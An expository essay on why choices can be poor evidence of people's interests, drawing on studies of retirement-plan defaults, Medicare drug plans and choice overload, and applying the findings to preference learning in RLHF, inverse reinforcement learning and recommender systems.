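# When choices are poor evidence of what is good for people: defaults, complexity, delayed costs and other sources of error in learning preferences

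## Revealed preferences, normative preferences and systems that learn from choices

Revealed preference is the idea that people's choices show what they want. A shopper who buys tea when coffee costs the same presumably likes tea better, and an economist who sees enough of these purchases can work out how she ranks many goods without asking her. Many AI systems, including chatbots, video feeds and route planners, rely on the same inference when they learn what to offer from people's ratings, clicks and journeys. But people also choose out of haste, habit or confusion, or because a seller persuaded them, and those choices can be poor evidence of what is good for them.

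Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, distinguish between revealed and normative preferences. A person's revealed preference is the ranking of options that would make her observed choices rational. Her normative preference, or welfare-relevant preference, is the ranking that represents her actual interests.

Before behavioural economics became influential in the 1980s and 1990s, economists saw little need to distinguish revealed preferences from normative ones. *Debiasing or regularisation?* summarises the consensus of the time, which held that people could rank any two options, that their rankings were consistent and unaffected by irrelevant features of the situation, and that their choices revealed those rankings. Economists used the rankings to measure each person's welfare. Behavioural research has since found systematic patterns in real choices that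 violate the assumptions of consistency and independence from context, and that nobody could plausibly count as part of a person's welfare. Researchers still disagree about whether a true preference lies behind such patterns.

### Ice cream and company stock

Beshears and colleagues say that a ten-year-old who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla reveals a legitimate preference, which the government should respect and ice cream parlours should cater to. The child can hardly be mistaken about which flavour she likes. They contrast her with a worker who puts all of her retirement savings into her employer's stock. In surveys, workers on average rate their employer's stock as less risky than a diversified mutual fund, although one company's failure can make its stock worthless while barely affecting the fund. The worker's choice therefore reflects both what she wants for her old age and, probably,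 a mistake about risk, and an observer who sees only the choice cannot tell how much each contributed.

The worker most likely holds her savings in a 401(k), a common type of American workplace retirement plan. With an older kind of pension, the employer promises the retiree a fixed monthly sum and has to make sure the money is there, but a 401(k) comes with no such promise. According to the US Department of Labor's *What You Should Know About Your Retirement Plan*, the employee in many cases decides how much of each pay cheque goes into her account before tax, and how to invest it among the plan's options. The employer may add money too, for instance by matching a percentage of what she puts in, and some employers contribute company stock. At retirement she gets the balance, which depends on the contributions, the performance of the investments and the fees, and which the federal government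 does not guarantee. Some plans enrol new employees automatically, at a set contribution and in a predetermined investment, and employees can then opt out.

Much of the evidence on how people's choices relate to their interests comes from these plans. The sums matter to the employees, and employers sometimes change the rules from one year to the next, so researchers can compare workers who had the same options under different arrangements. But this evidence is about American employees and their savings, and it does not establish how far the findings apply to someone scrolling through videos or rating a chatbot's answers.

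### Five conditions

Beshears and colleagues name five conditions under which choices are least likely to reveal normative preferences. Under passive choice, people end up with the default, the option they get by doing nothing. Complexity leads people to put off choosing, avoid the more complicated options and misjudge the value of those they do consider. With limited personal experience, people lack the feedback that could teach them a choice was a mistake. Third-party marketing lets someone with an interest in the outcome influence the choice. In intertemporal choice, where costs and benefits fall at different times, people may plan one thing and do another when the time comes.

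Beshears and colleagues call these conditions "red flags" that increase the likelihood of a gap between revealed and normative preferences, but they do not quantify the increase. Finding one of the conditions does not prove that someone made a mistake. A worker who stays with her plan's default may have read the documents and decided that it suits her, and her record will look the same as that of a colleague who never read them. Beshears and colleagues do not conclude that economists should discard choices as evidence, and the six methods they propose for recovering normative preferences all use what people do or report.

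### How a preference learner works

A preference learner is any system that infers what people want from their choices, ratings or other behaviour. It needs a record of that behaviour and a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how preferences produce behaviour. The model gives the probability of each thing a person might do, given what she wants. The learner uses the model to search for the preferences that would have made the recorded behaviour most probable. The result is a reward function, which estimates what people want by giving each outcome a numerical score. A developer can then build a system designed to achieve high scores, including in situations that the record never covered.

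Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function from behaviour over time, often from demonstrations by people who are good at a task. It is appealing because nobody has to write the reward function down, which is hard even for a task as ordinary as scrambling an egg. The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust (2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*) is in Google Maps. Its engineers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and route recommendations based on the estimate improved overall route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

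Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way of shaping the behaviour of chatbots. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages. Human annotators compare two responses and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) points out that this procedure uses preferences as a stand-in for values, an approach that rests on revealed preference theory from economics.

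Recommender systems choose which videos, posts or products to show a user. They learn mostly from engagement, such as clicks, viewing time and return visits. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, observe that many papers on recommender systems treat the task as showing people the items they are most likely to engage with, presuming that these are the items they find most rewarding. Nobody asks users for a judgment, and they may not know that the system treats their behaviour as one.

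### The Boltzmann-rational model

No learner can assume that people always pick the best option, because the same person will often choose differently on different days. The behavioural model therefore has to leave room for some scatter. The most common choice in machine learning, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, is the Boltzmann-rational model, which takes its name from a distribution in physics. It makes the probability of choosing an option a proportional to the exponential of the option's value:

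P(a) ∝ exp(β · u(a))

Here u(a) is the value of the option to the person, or its expected value if the outcome is uncertain. Dividing each exponential by their sum over all the options on offer gives probabilities that add up to one. The rationality parameter β sets how closely choice follows value. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the probability of choosing the best option approaches one.

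With only two options, a and b, the formula reduces to

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (u(a) − u(b))))

so that only the difference in value counts. Statisticians know this form, with β set to 1, as the Bradley–Terry model, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists it as the basis of the most common method for training reward models. Training starts with arbitrary scores. For each comparison, the training program computes the probability that the current scores give to the annotator's actual pick, and it adjusts the scores to make that probability higher. Nobody has to say how good a response is, only which of two is better.

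Turning the formula round gives the rule for reading values off choices:

u(a) − u(b) = (1/β) · ln(P(a) / P(b))

Suppose that annotators prefer response A to response B in 75 out of 100 comparisons. The odds are three to one, so with β = 1 the learner scores A higher than B by the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.10. An even split would give a difference of zero, and a 90 percent preference would give about 2.20. These differences add up, so if B beats a third response, C, in 75 percent of comparisons, A scores about 2.20 higher than C. The model then predicts that A will beat C in 90 percent of comparisons, even if no annotator has compared them.

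Adding the same amount to every score changes none of the probabilities, so the scores have no natural zero and, as Rawat and Rust put it, only differences in value are identified. The scores also have no natural unit. With β = 2, the same 75 percent share gives a difference of 0.55, and two-way comparisons alone cannot show which β is right.

### Random error and systematic error

The scatter in the formula has two common readings. In the economists' version, which Rawat and Rust set out, the person always chooses the option that is best for her at that moment, but part of its appeal is invisible to outsiders and varies from one occasion to the next. Some machine learning methods instead treat the scatter as mistakes. On either reading the scatter is random, favouring no option over another. The formula has no term for systematic error, which pushes choices in a particular direction, so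 a learner that uses it counts the effect of that error as preference.

An invented case with the retirement saver's two investments shows the difference. Suppose β is 1 and a diversified fund is worth 1.10 more to workers than their employer's stock. The formula then predicts that 75 percent of them will choose the fund. If workers choose more carelessly, with β at 0.5, the share falls to about 63 percent. A learner that still assumes β = 1 will underestimate the fund's advantage, but it will rank the two investments correctly, since random error alone cannot bring the better option's expected share below half. Now suppose β is 1 again, but workers underestimate the stock's risk, which adds 2.20 to its apparent value. The stock looks 1.10 better than the fund, 75 percent choose it, and the learner records a preference of 1.10 for the stock. More choices of the same kind would make this estimate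 more precise without correcting it.

Beshears and colleagues make the same distinction. If people's choices equal the optimal choice plus noise that averages about zero, the average choice is still informative about what is good for them, although it hides differences between people. If the noise has some other average, the average choice is misleading. They consider holdings of employer stock a likely example of the second case, but add in a footnote that large random errors could produce the same pattern. Workers do not sell their employer's stock short, so errors on the low side stop at zero, while errors on the high side have no comparable limit. When the range of options is limited in this way, errors that would otherwise balance out can be skewed in one direction.

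A behavioural model is misspecified when it differs from the way people actually choose. Estimating β from the data cannot correct every such error, because β only sets how noisy the Boltzmann model takes a person's choices to be. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Gaurav Ghosal and colleagues, 2022) simulates people who give too little weight to later rewards, and points out that no positive β makes such a person Boltzmann-rational. *Human irrationality* (Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which a simulated person walks through a grid with one reward close by and a larger one further off. She sees at most four steps ahead, so she heads for the near reward. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality treats her as having weighed both, and infers that the near reward cannot be much smaller than the far one. Across the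 paper's simulations, using the wrong behavioural model made the learner's estimates much worse than the irrationality itself did when the learner knew its type and degree.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tested how systematic errors in preference labels affect a language model. They used nearly 30,000 test questions about common biases, such as anchoring, which is leaning too heavily on the first piece of information. For each question they paired the least biased answer, which they counted as correct, with the most biased one, and they marked the biased answer as preferred in three comparisons out of four. The language model gave the correct answer 42.4 percent of the time before training and about 1.7 percent of the time after RLHF on these labels with a fixed β. The results were similar for all four fixed values of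 β that they tried. When they split the labels evenly between correct and biased answers, the model scored 47.9 percent, so wrong labels did not ruin its accuracy as long as they were not the majority. The steep drop with three-to-one labels probably comes from the last stage of RLHF, which can train the language model to give the biased answer every time even if the reward model scores that answer only somewhat higher. The labels were artificial, however, so the experiment measures the harm from lopsided errors but not how common such errors are among real annotators.

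Ghafouri and colleagues accept that when 75 percent of choices favour one response, that share can be a fair measure of a weak preference. They also accept that disagreement is mostly random error when annotators understand the criterion in the same way, hold stable views and answer through an interface that does not distort them. Clear differences in quality between two responses plausibly meet these conditions. Questions of value often do not, and the formula used to infer preferences from choices cannot distinguish a weak preference from a habit of favouring whichever response comes first. In two datasets of human ratings, they removed the annotators whose answers were most inconsistent. The majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful reversed for 18.6 percent of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If the inconsistency had been random error around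 a shared view, the averages should have stayed roughly the same. The averages may also have moved because the inconsistent annotators had different values from the rest.

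## Passive choice: what accepting a default shows

A default pushes everyone's choice the same way, so the errors it causes do not average out. Beshears and colleagues report the effect of changing the default in the retirement plans of four American companies. At first, new employees had to sign up to join the plan (an opt-in rule). Six months after joining the company, between 25 and 43 percent had enrolled, although three of the four companies offered a large match on contributions. After the companies switched to automatic enrolment, between 86 and 96 percent of new employees were in the plan after six months.

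Defaults have similar effects on almost every other decision about these plans, including how much people contribute and which funds they hold. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2001), in *Defined Contribution Pensions*, found that the vast majority of automatically enrolled employees kept the contribution rate and fund their employer had picked. Few employees had chosen that rate and fund when they had to sign up themselves.

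### The same workers under two defaults

Suppose that 35 percent of workers enrol under an opt-in rule and 90 percent under automatic enrolment. These are illustrative figures from within the ranges at the four companies. A Boltzmann-rational learner with β = 1 reads the value of enrolling, compared with not enrolling, from the odds:

Opt-in: ln(0.35 / 0.65) ≈ −0.62

Automatic enrolment: ln(0.90 / 0.10) ≈ +2.20

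The learner infers from the first group that workers would rather stay out of the plan, and from the second that they strongly want to be in it. Yet the plan is the same, and there is no reason to think that the workers differ. Adjusting β would not change the sign of either estimate. If the learner pooled equal numbers of workers from the two groups, it would find 62.5 percent enrolled and infer a value of +0.51. That value would rise or fall with the share of employers who enrol people automatically, even if no worker changed her mind about saving.

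A behavioural model with a term for the default does better. Let v be the value of enrolling and d the pull of the default, which favours staying out under the opt-in rule and enrolling under the automatic one:

v − d = −0.62

v + d = +2.20

The solution is v ≈ 0.79 and d ≈ 1.41. The default then counts for nearly twice as much as the plan, and the model predicts that about 69 percent of workers would enrol if neither option were the default. But two unknowns can always fit two observations, so the data do not test the assumption that the default pulls equally hard in both directions. The data fit equally well with a model in which 55 percent of workers take whatever the default is and the other 45 percent ignore it. In that case, the behaviour of the 55 percent carries no information about what they want. The economists Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck have studied when the preferences of people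 who ignore the default can be used to estimate the preferences of those who follow it.

### Why people stay

What a learner should infer from people's tendency to accept defaults depends on why they accept them. Employees may take the default as advice, believing that whoever set it had carefully considered what would suit them. Acceptance then shows that they trust their employer, and it is good evidence of their interests only if that trust is justified. Employers often had other reasons for the default they set. Choi and colleagues note that many companies became interested in automatic enrolment because they kept failing tax rules that limit how far a plan may favour highly paid staff, and hoped it would lead more lower-paid staff to join.

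Opting out may also cost more than it is worth. The cost can include filling in a form, reading about the plan or working out how much to save. Write v* for the value of the person's best option, v_d for the value of the default and c for the cost of leaving it. If she weighs these things correctly, she leaves when

v* − v_d > c

and otherwise stays. Her acceptance then shows that the default is at most c worse for her than the best option. With a small c that is useful evidence, and with a large one it says little.

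Someone who procrastinates may know that the default is wrong for her and plan to change it soon. One more day of delay does little harm, so she puts it off again, and the days add up to a large loss. Present bias, the extra weight people give to immediate burdens and benefits, makes this more likely. A learner that treats her acceptance as a preference will infer that she wants something she has already decided against. Someone who is inattentive has made no decision, because she has not thought about the default or does not know that she can change it. Her acceptance is compatible with any preference.

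A survey by Choi and colleagues fits the account of procrastination. In January 2001 they asked employees of a large American food company about their retirement savings and matched the 195 usable responses to the company's records. Out of every 100 respondents, 68 said they were saving too little. Of those 68, 24 planned to raise their contributions in the next few months, and only 3 of the 24 did so within four months. People who said they saved too little did contribute less, putting an average of 5.8 percent of their pay into the plan, against 9.0 percent for those who thought their rate was about right.

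The sample was small, and the final figure depends on what six or seven people did. Choi and colleagues also acknowledge that they do not know what respondents meant by saving too little. Some may have meant that they would save more if they earned more, in which case they could already have made the best choice they could afford. Even so, most of these employees said when asked that they saved too little, and a learner with access only to the contribution records would miss that.

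The people who stay with one default may not be those who would stay with another. *Who is a Passive Saver Under Opt-in and Auto-Enrollment?* links retirement accounts to survey answers and finds that financial literacy plays an important role in active saving choices under an opt-in rule. Under automatic enrolment, present bias matters most among the behavioural traits the paper measures. A learner therefore cannot assume that an estimate of how passive a person is in one plan holds in another.

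### A savings account in Afghanistan

Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, ran an experiment to separate the explanations with Roshan, Afghanistan's largest mobile phone operator. Roshan paid its staff through their phones and was about to offer them a savings account. A lottery assigned each of 949 employees a default contribution of 0 or 5 percent of salary and a company match of 0, 25 or 50 percent on their savings. Employees could set their contribution anywhere from 0 to 10 percent. They could withdraw their own money at any time, but lost the match if they did so in the first six months.

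After two months, the shares of employees contributing were as follows:

| Employer's match | Default of 0 percent | Default of 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 48% |
| 25 percent | 27% | 71% |
| 50 percent | 57% | 86% |

On average, the 5 percent default raised participation by 40 percentage points, about as much as a 50 percent match. These employees did respond to the match, but many accepted a default of zero even when saving would have earned them a substantial bonus.

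Employees probably didn't keep their defaults because they took them as advice, since everyone knew that a lottery had set them. Among employees who had a 50 percent match and started at zero, only one moved to 5 percent, the default for other employees. Most of those who began to save chose the maximum of 10 percent. Paperwork probably doesn't explain why employees kept their defaults either, since they could change their rate with a call, a visit, an email or a text message, and 87 percent said that they fully understood the account.

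To test for inattention, Blumenstock and colleagues sent some employees a text message stating their current rate and the number to call to change it. Only 6 of 224 changed it. They offered another randomly chosen group a telephone consultation about their savings, and 54 of 469 changed their rate. Of those, 47 had asked for help calculating how much they would save at different rates. Employees chose whether to ask for this help, so those who asked may already have been keener to switch. The researchers also measured present bias by having employees choose between payments on different dates. Strongly present-biased employees were about 9 percentage points more likely to stay with their default than those at the other end of the range.

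Blumenstock and colleagues conclude that the default effect arose largely because choosing a savings rate takes mental effort, and present-biased employees kept putting it off. The evidence favours this explanation over the alternatives they tested, but it leaves much unexplained. Even the consultation changed contributions for only about one in nine of the employees assigned to it, though some of the others had already chosen their own rate.

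After the six months, the company withdrew the match and asked every employee to decide whether to save from then on, with no default. Among those who had started with a default contribution of zero and no match, 34 percent chose to save, compared with 1 percent when saving required opting in. The earlier zero was probably a poor guide to what many of these people wanted, although their views may have changed over the six months.

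The original default still affected these active decisions. Among employees who had never received a match, about 50 percent of those whose default was 5 percent chose to save, 16 percentage points more than those whose default was zero. Employees enrolled by the lottery were also more likely to say they could afford to save. They may have learned something true about their budgets or become used to the deductions. Either way, a researcher who asked only at the end would have recorded different preferences in two groups that began alike.

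### Enrolment and savings

Large effects on enrolment need not mean large effects on savings. At the three companies that Choi and colleagues followed in 2001, participation under the opt-in rule was 26 to 43 percent after six months and 65 to 69 percent after three years. Participation under automatic enrolment was still more than 30 points higher at three years, but many employees who had looked uninterested in saving were only slow to start. The learner can therefore reach different conclusions depending on when enrolment is recorded, since it infers a value of −0.62 at 35 percent enrolment and +0.71 at 67 percent. Some of the rise may have come from non-participants leaving the company, but many late joiners had presumably wanted the plan earlier.

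Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, estimate how much of the extra enrolment turns into retirement savings. They compare 62,430 employees hired in the year after nine companies introduced automatic savings policies with 55,937 hired in the year before. For each employee, they calculate the steady contribution rate that would have produced the same savings, after subtracting money withdrawn on leaving the job. Automatic enrolment raised this rate by 0.6 percent of income. Adding automatic escalation, which increases contributions every year unless the employee objects, raised it by another 0.2 percent at companies that already had automatic enrolment. The average effect of the policies across the nine companies was 0.6 percent of income, compared with 2.6 percent in a simple projection from the first year of employment.

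The effect is smaller partly because of employees' own choices. Those hired under the old rule raised their contributions faster than the others and made up much of the difference. Many employees also turned down automatic escalation. In a wider sample of 21 plans, only 43 percent accepted the first increase and 29 percent the third. Other causes had little to do with employees' preferences. Many left before they were fully entitled to the employer's match, and companies could legally pay out balances under $1,000 to departing staff who gave no instructions. Departing employees cashed out 42 percent of the money in their accounts. The sample of nine companies is small, and the long-run estimate assumes that people who change jobs behave the same way at a new employer with the same plan.

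*Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) finds a similar pattern in over 100 American plans and a representative British panel. Automatic enrolment raises participation and contributions after 12 months, but by 36 months the average gain in savings is modest. British workers also offset some of the effect when they changed jobs. Those whose previous employer had been subject to automatic enrolment were about 13 percentage points less likely to join an opt-in plan in their next job (*Online Appendix for Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*). They may have felt that they had already saved enough, or expected the new employer to enrol them soon. Experience of a default therefore does not always create a habit of saving, although in Afghanistan enrolment by default did make people more likely to save later.

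### What a cost of $250 implies

Staying with a poor default costs workers less than it seems to if they can catch up later. Earlier researchers looked at the matching payments and tax advantages that employees gave up by not joining, and inferred that the effort or distress of leaving the default must be equivalent to losing thousands of dollars. In an early draft of his paper, *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, Choukhmane (2019) points out that a worker who contributes nothing this year can contribute more in later years and recover much of what she gave up. Choi and colleagues, describing his model, explain that a match is also worth less to a new employee if she will lose part of it by leaving within two years. When the model includes both features, a cost of about $250 per change is enough to reproduce the employees' behaviour.

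By the inequality above, a worker with that cost who stays with her default is at most about $250 worse off, in her own estimation, than if she had switched. Her acceptance would then be reasonable evidence of what she wants, and would do her almost no harm. Choukhmane finds that automatic enrolment improves welfare if the policymaker is paternalistic or has a strong preference for redistribution. A policymaker who judged welfare by workers' own patience and did not care about redistribution would have little reason to override their choices. But the $250 covers forms and professional advice as well as the mental effort of paying attention and finding the right savings rate, so it does not show which of these causes the inertia.

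Some evidence from pensions suggests that people leave a default more often when it suits them less. Participation fell slightly at 101 American plans that already enrolled people automatically and then raised the default contribution. The drop was about 3 percentage points when the increase was four percent of salary. Beshears, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Enrollment with a 12% Default Contribution Rate*, studied a plan with an unusually high default. One year after being hired, 25 percent of employees had not opted out of the default, compared with about half in plans with lower defaults. The employer matched only contributions above 12 percent of income, so 12 percent was probably a poor choice for almost everyone. The published version, *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate*, reports that those who stayed at 12 percent earned about a third less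 than their contribution rate would have predicted, so the people who stay longest at a high default may be the ones who can least afford it.

### Medicare patients in the wrong drug plan

Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, covers prescription drugs through competing private plans. Low-income patients can join some of these plans for free and pay only a few dollars per prescription, so for them the main difference between plans is which drugs each one covers. The programme assigns these patients to a free plan at random unless they choose one, and Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues (2023) use this random assignment in *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects*.

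Only 16 percent of new patients chose a plan before their coverage began, and after five years only 45 percent had ever made an active choice. Most patients had at least five free plans to choose from, so random assignment would have given no more than 20 percent of them the one they liked best. Since 84 percent accepted their assignment, at least 64 percent of a group with five options accepted a plan that was not their favourite.

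When a plan's price rises above the government subsidy, the programme moves the patients it had placed there to another plan, again at random, unless they object. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues compared patients whose plans were priced just below and just above the subsidy. Fewer than 1 percent changed plans when the default was to stay, and about 97 percent did when the default was to move. Keeping the old plan would have cost the second group a few dollars a month, but the researchers estimate that this cost explains at most a quarter of the difference. A learner given only the enrolment records would infer that the first group wanted to keep their plans and the second wanted to leave.

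Brot-Goldberg and colleagues then asked whether people were more likely to reject a bad assignment. They measured each new plan's fit by the share of the patient's previous prescriptions it covered. Assignment to one of the worst-fitting plans cut drug spending by 12.6 percent, compared with 4.3 percent for other plans. Yet patients in the worst-fitting plans were only 2.3 percentage points more likely to make an active choice than those in the best-fitting ones. Among the patients for whom the choice of plan mattered most, the worst assignments reduced drug spending by nearly 30 percent, and 92.4 percent of these patients still made no active choice.

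The cost of opting out could explain this only if it varied strangely between patients. A patient in this last group lost about $1,112 worth of drugs a year and could have returned to her old plan for at most $72. If she valued the drugs at their price, her other costs of opting out must have exceeded $1,040. That would have to be true of 92.4 percent of these patients. Another 3.4 percent would have to face almost no cost, because they made an active choice even when their assigned plan fitted them well, and only 4.2 percent would fall in between.

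The researchers found a further problem with this explanation in the records of 32,852 patients whose plans had closed. If each person found choosing equally hard every time, nearly everyone would either always choose or never choose, but 26.5 percent had chosen actively on only one of two occasions. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues therefore favour the explanation that patients' attention varies for reasons unrelated to the stakes, and that some patients do not know they can switch. They cannot rule out that the difficulty of choosing varies over time, for example because of bouts of exhaustion. They also had to assume a value for the lost drugs. If all drugs in a therapeutic class were perfect substitutes for each other, the average loss from reassignment would be 2.1 percent of consumption rather than 6.4 percent.

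The two studies conflict only if $250 is meant as the general price of leaving a default. At that price, most patients facing a loss of $1,000 should have switched. Choukhmane's model assumes that people weigh the cost of changing against the benefit, and he estimates how large that cost would have to be to fit their savings. His estimate shows that a small cost can explain the pattern, but it doesn't prove that workers weighed costs and benefits, because some could have caught up after noticing the plan at a random moment. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues can test that assumption because a lottery decided how bad each patient's default was, but their results concern poor and elderly patients choosing drug coverage. Workers may watch their pay more closely than patients watch lists of covered drugs.

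Inattention plays a part in pensions as well. In *Opt-in or Opt-out?*, Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter found that automatically enrolling low-income employees in Germany's public pension system raised participation by 23 percentage points, although most of those enrolled opted out. The effect was stronger among people who did not know whether they were enrolled. The evidence suggests that accepting a default is informative in some settings and almost uninformative in others. Researchers can find out which by varying the quality of the default and checking whether more people opt out when it is worse.

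### Learning from inaction

AI systems collect a great deal of passive data. When a video platform starts the next clip automatically, a viewer who does nothing adds to the platform's viewing time, whether she is enjoying the clip or has fallen asleep. A user may leave a writing assistant's sentence in place because it is good, because it is adequate, or because she has not read it. Chatbot developers may take no complaint as a sign that an answer was satisfactory. In each case the designer has chosen what happens if the user does nothing, just as the employer does with a pension.

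How much a learner can conclude from inaction depends on how much more likely a dissatisfied person is to act than a satisfied one. Among the Medicare patients with most at stake, 96.6 percent of those with the best-fitting plans did nothing, compared with 92.4 percent of those with the worst-fitting plans. By Bayes' rule, a patient's inaction should multiply the odds that she had the best-fitting rather than the worst-fitting plan by 96.6 / 92.4, or about 1.05, which is hardly any evidence. An active choice is stronger evidence, because it multiplies the odds that she had the worst-fitting plan by 7.6 / 3.4, or about 2.2.

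A Boltzmann-rational learner that treats staying as a choice draws a much stronger conclusion from the same data. From the 92.4 percent who kept the worst-fitting plans, it infers that those plans are better than the alternatives by ln(0.924 / 0.076), or about 2.5. The Medicare study doesn't show whether complaints about a chatbot are more or less informative than opt-outs from a drug plan, but a developer who treats silence as approval has assumed an answer. She could test that assumption by switching autoplay off for a random group of viewers, or by asking a sample of silent users what they thought.

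Researchers have also deliberately tried to learn preferences from inaction. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that a room people live in already reflects what they want. Suppose a robot finds a vase intact on the shortest route across a room. The person who lives there must have been walking around the vase, so the robot can infer that she does not want it broken. The method assumes that a Boltzmann-rational person acted in the histories that could have led to the present state, and searches for the reward function that makes that state most probable.

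Shah and colleagues include a case in which the method fails. They move the vase to a spot on the robot's route that the person would never have crossed on the way to her own goal. She never had to go out of her way to spare the vase, so the method infers almost nothing about its value from finding it intact, and the robot breaks it. The method is right to infer so little, because leaving something alone is evidence of a preference only if the person had some reason to do otherwise.

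The original method had to consider every possible past, which is practical only in small grid worlds. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) instead uses neural networks to estimate what probably happened just before a given state. Working backwards this way, the system learned to reproduce skills of simulated robots, in some cases from a single snapshot. In both papers, the states came from simulated agents pursuing a goal, but people also leave things as they are out of inertia. A box may have stood in a hallway for a year because nobody got round to moving it. A robot that assumes its owners would have moved an unwanted box will infer that they like it there.

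## Complexity: too many options, or options too hard to compare

People often delay a decision that is hard to work out and end up with the default, like the employees in Afghanistan who kept putting off choosing a savings rate. Beshears and colleagues note that complexity also biases choices, because people tend to avoid complicated alternatives, and adds noise, because they misjudge options they do not fully understand.

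A preference learner draws a different wrong conclusion from each effect. If people delay choosing, it infers that they like what they already have. If they avoid a complicated option, it infers that they dislike what the option offers, when they may only have disliked the work of understanding it. If they misjudge options at random, it underestimates how strongly they prefer some options to others. Random errors also mean that buyers of a complicated product will overrate it on average, because people who overrate it are more likely to buy it than people who underrate it.

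### Fund menus in retirement plans

American savers could choose from 8,454 mutual funds at the end of 2005. A typical retirement plan narrowed this to about 14 investments, but employees could divide their money among these in any proportion and usually contribute anything up to 15 or 20 percent of their pay. Beshears and colleagues cite research showing that for every 10 additional funds in a plan, participation was 1.5 to 2.0 percentage points lower and the average share of savings in equities was 3.3 points lower.

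Both figures are correlations. Companies decide how many funds to offer, and those with long menus may employ different kinds of people. An experiment gives some support to the result for equities. People in it were more likely to pick a simple, risk-free investment over a complex, risky one when they had more investments to choose from. If long menus do steer people away from equities, a learner that compares two plans will infer that employees with the longer menu are more afraid of risk. The effect on participation is small even if long menus cause it. If 10 extra funds cut participation from 70 to 68 percent, a Boltzmann-rational learner with β = 1 would lower its estimate of the plan's value from 0.85 to 0.75.

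Making enrolment simpler had a larger effect. Two companies offered employees who had not joined the plan a single contribution rate and mix of funds, which they could accept or ignore. Participation rose by 10 to 22 percentage points. Employees could still choose any other rate or mix, so the number of options had not changed, and the obstacle was probably the work of choosing among them. The offer may also have served as a reminder, or employees may have taken the suggested rate as advice.

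### The jam experiment and its replications

Choice overload occurs when having more options makes people choose worse, choose later or not choose at all. This cannot happen in the standard economic model, because a person can always ignore options she does not want.

In 2000 the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published the best-known evidence for choice overload. They set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery store, with 6 jams on some days and 24 on others, and gave a one-dollar coupon to everyone who stopped. The larger display attracted more shoppers, but only 3 percent of those who stopped bought a jam, compared with 30 percent at the smaller display (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010, *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*). The size of the display may have affected which shoppers stopped, so Dean, Ravindran and Stoye (2022), in *A Better Test of Choice Overload*,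 prefer to count everyone who passed. By that measure, 2 percent bought jam on the days with 24 jams and 12 percent on the days with 6.

A Boltzmann-rational learner cannot make sense of these figures. Suppose it gives every jam the same value v, with buying nothing at zero and β = 1. The probability that a shopper buys one of n jams is then

P(buy) = n · exp(v) / (1 + n · exp(v))

From the small table, the learner infers that v is about −3.8, which implies that 35 percent of shoppers would buy from a table of 24. From the large table, it infers that v is about −7.1, so it has to conclude that shoppers liked jam far less on the days when more jams were on display.

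Iyengar and Lepper found something similar with chocolates. People who chose from 30 chocolates rated the one they picked at 5.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 for people who chose from 6. When offered a box of chocolates or money as payment, 12 percent of the first group took the chocolates, compared with 48 percent of the second.

Later experiments often failed to find the effect. Scheibehenne repeated the jam study with 504 people in a German supermarket and found no harm from the larger display. His dissertation, *The Effect of Having Too Much Choice* (2008), reports three replications with 850 participants in total, none of which showed overload. He then worked with Greifeneder and Todd to combine 63 comparisons from 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants. Larger sets of options made people worse off by 0.02 standard deviations on average, with a 95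 percent confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12. Journal articles reported more overload than unpublished manuscripts, and early studies reported more than later ones, so the first results probably made the effect look more common than it was.

One of the 50 experiments offered 191 people either 6 or 63 mutual funds, and the number of funds made no difference to their choices. This is a reason to be cautious about the correlations from retirement plans.

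### When more options do harm

An average effect near zero can result from harm in some situations and benefits in others. The results Scheibehenne and colleagues collected varied much more than chance would explain, although a few studies with large effects in either direction accounted for most of the variation. People who already knew what they liked did better with more options. In one experiment with chocolates, a larger set produced an overload effect of 0.72 standard deviations among people who had no ideal chocolate in mind, and an effect of 0.36 in the opposite direction among people who had one. Each group had fewer than 50 people.

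Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, analysed 99 results from 7,202 participants and found more support for the hypothesis. A larger set is more likely to do harm when the task is difficult (for instance, because time is short), when the options are hard to compare, when people are unsure what they want, and when they mainly want to get the decision over with. After accounting for these circumstances, they found a statistically significant overall effect of the number of options.

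They also concluded that satisfaction, regret, putting off the choice and switching afterwards were interchangeable measures of overload. McShane and Böckenholt (2017), in *Multilevel Multivariate Meta-analysis with Application to Choice Overload*, used a more detailed statistical model and found that the effect differs substantially with the measure. A learner that records only purchases, or only answers to satisfaction surveys, may therefore miss overload that the other measure would detect.

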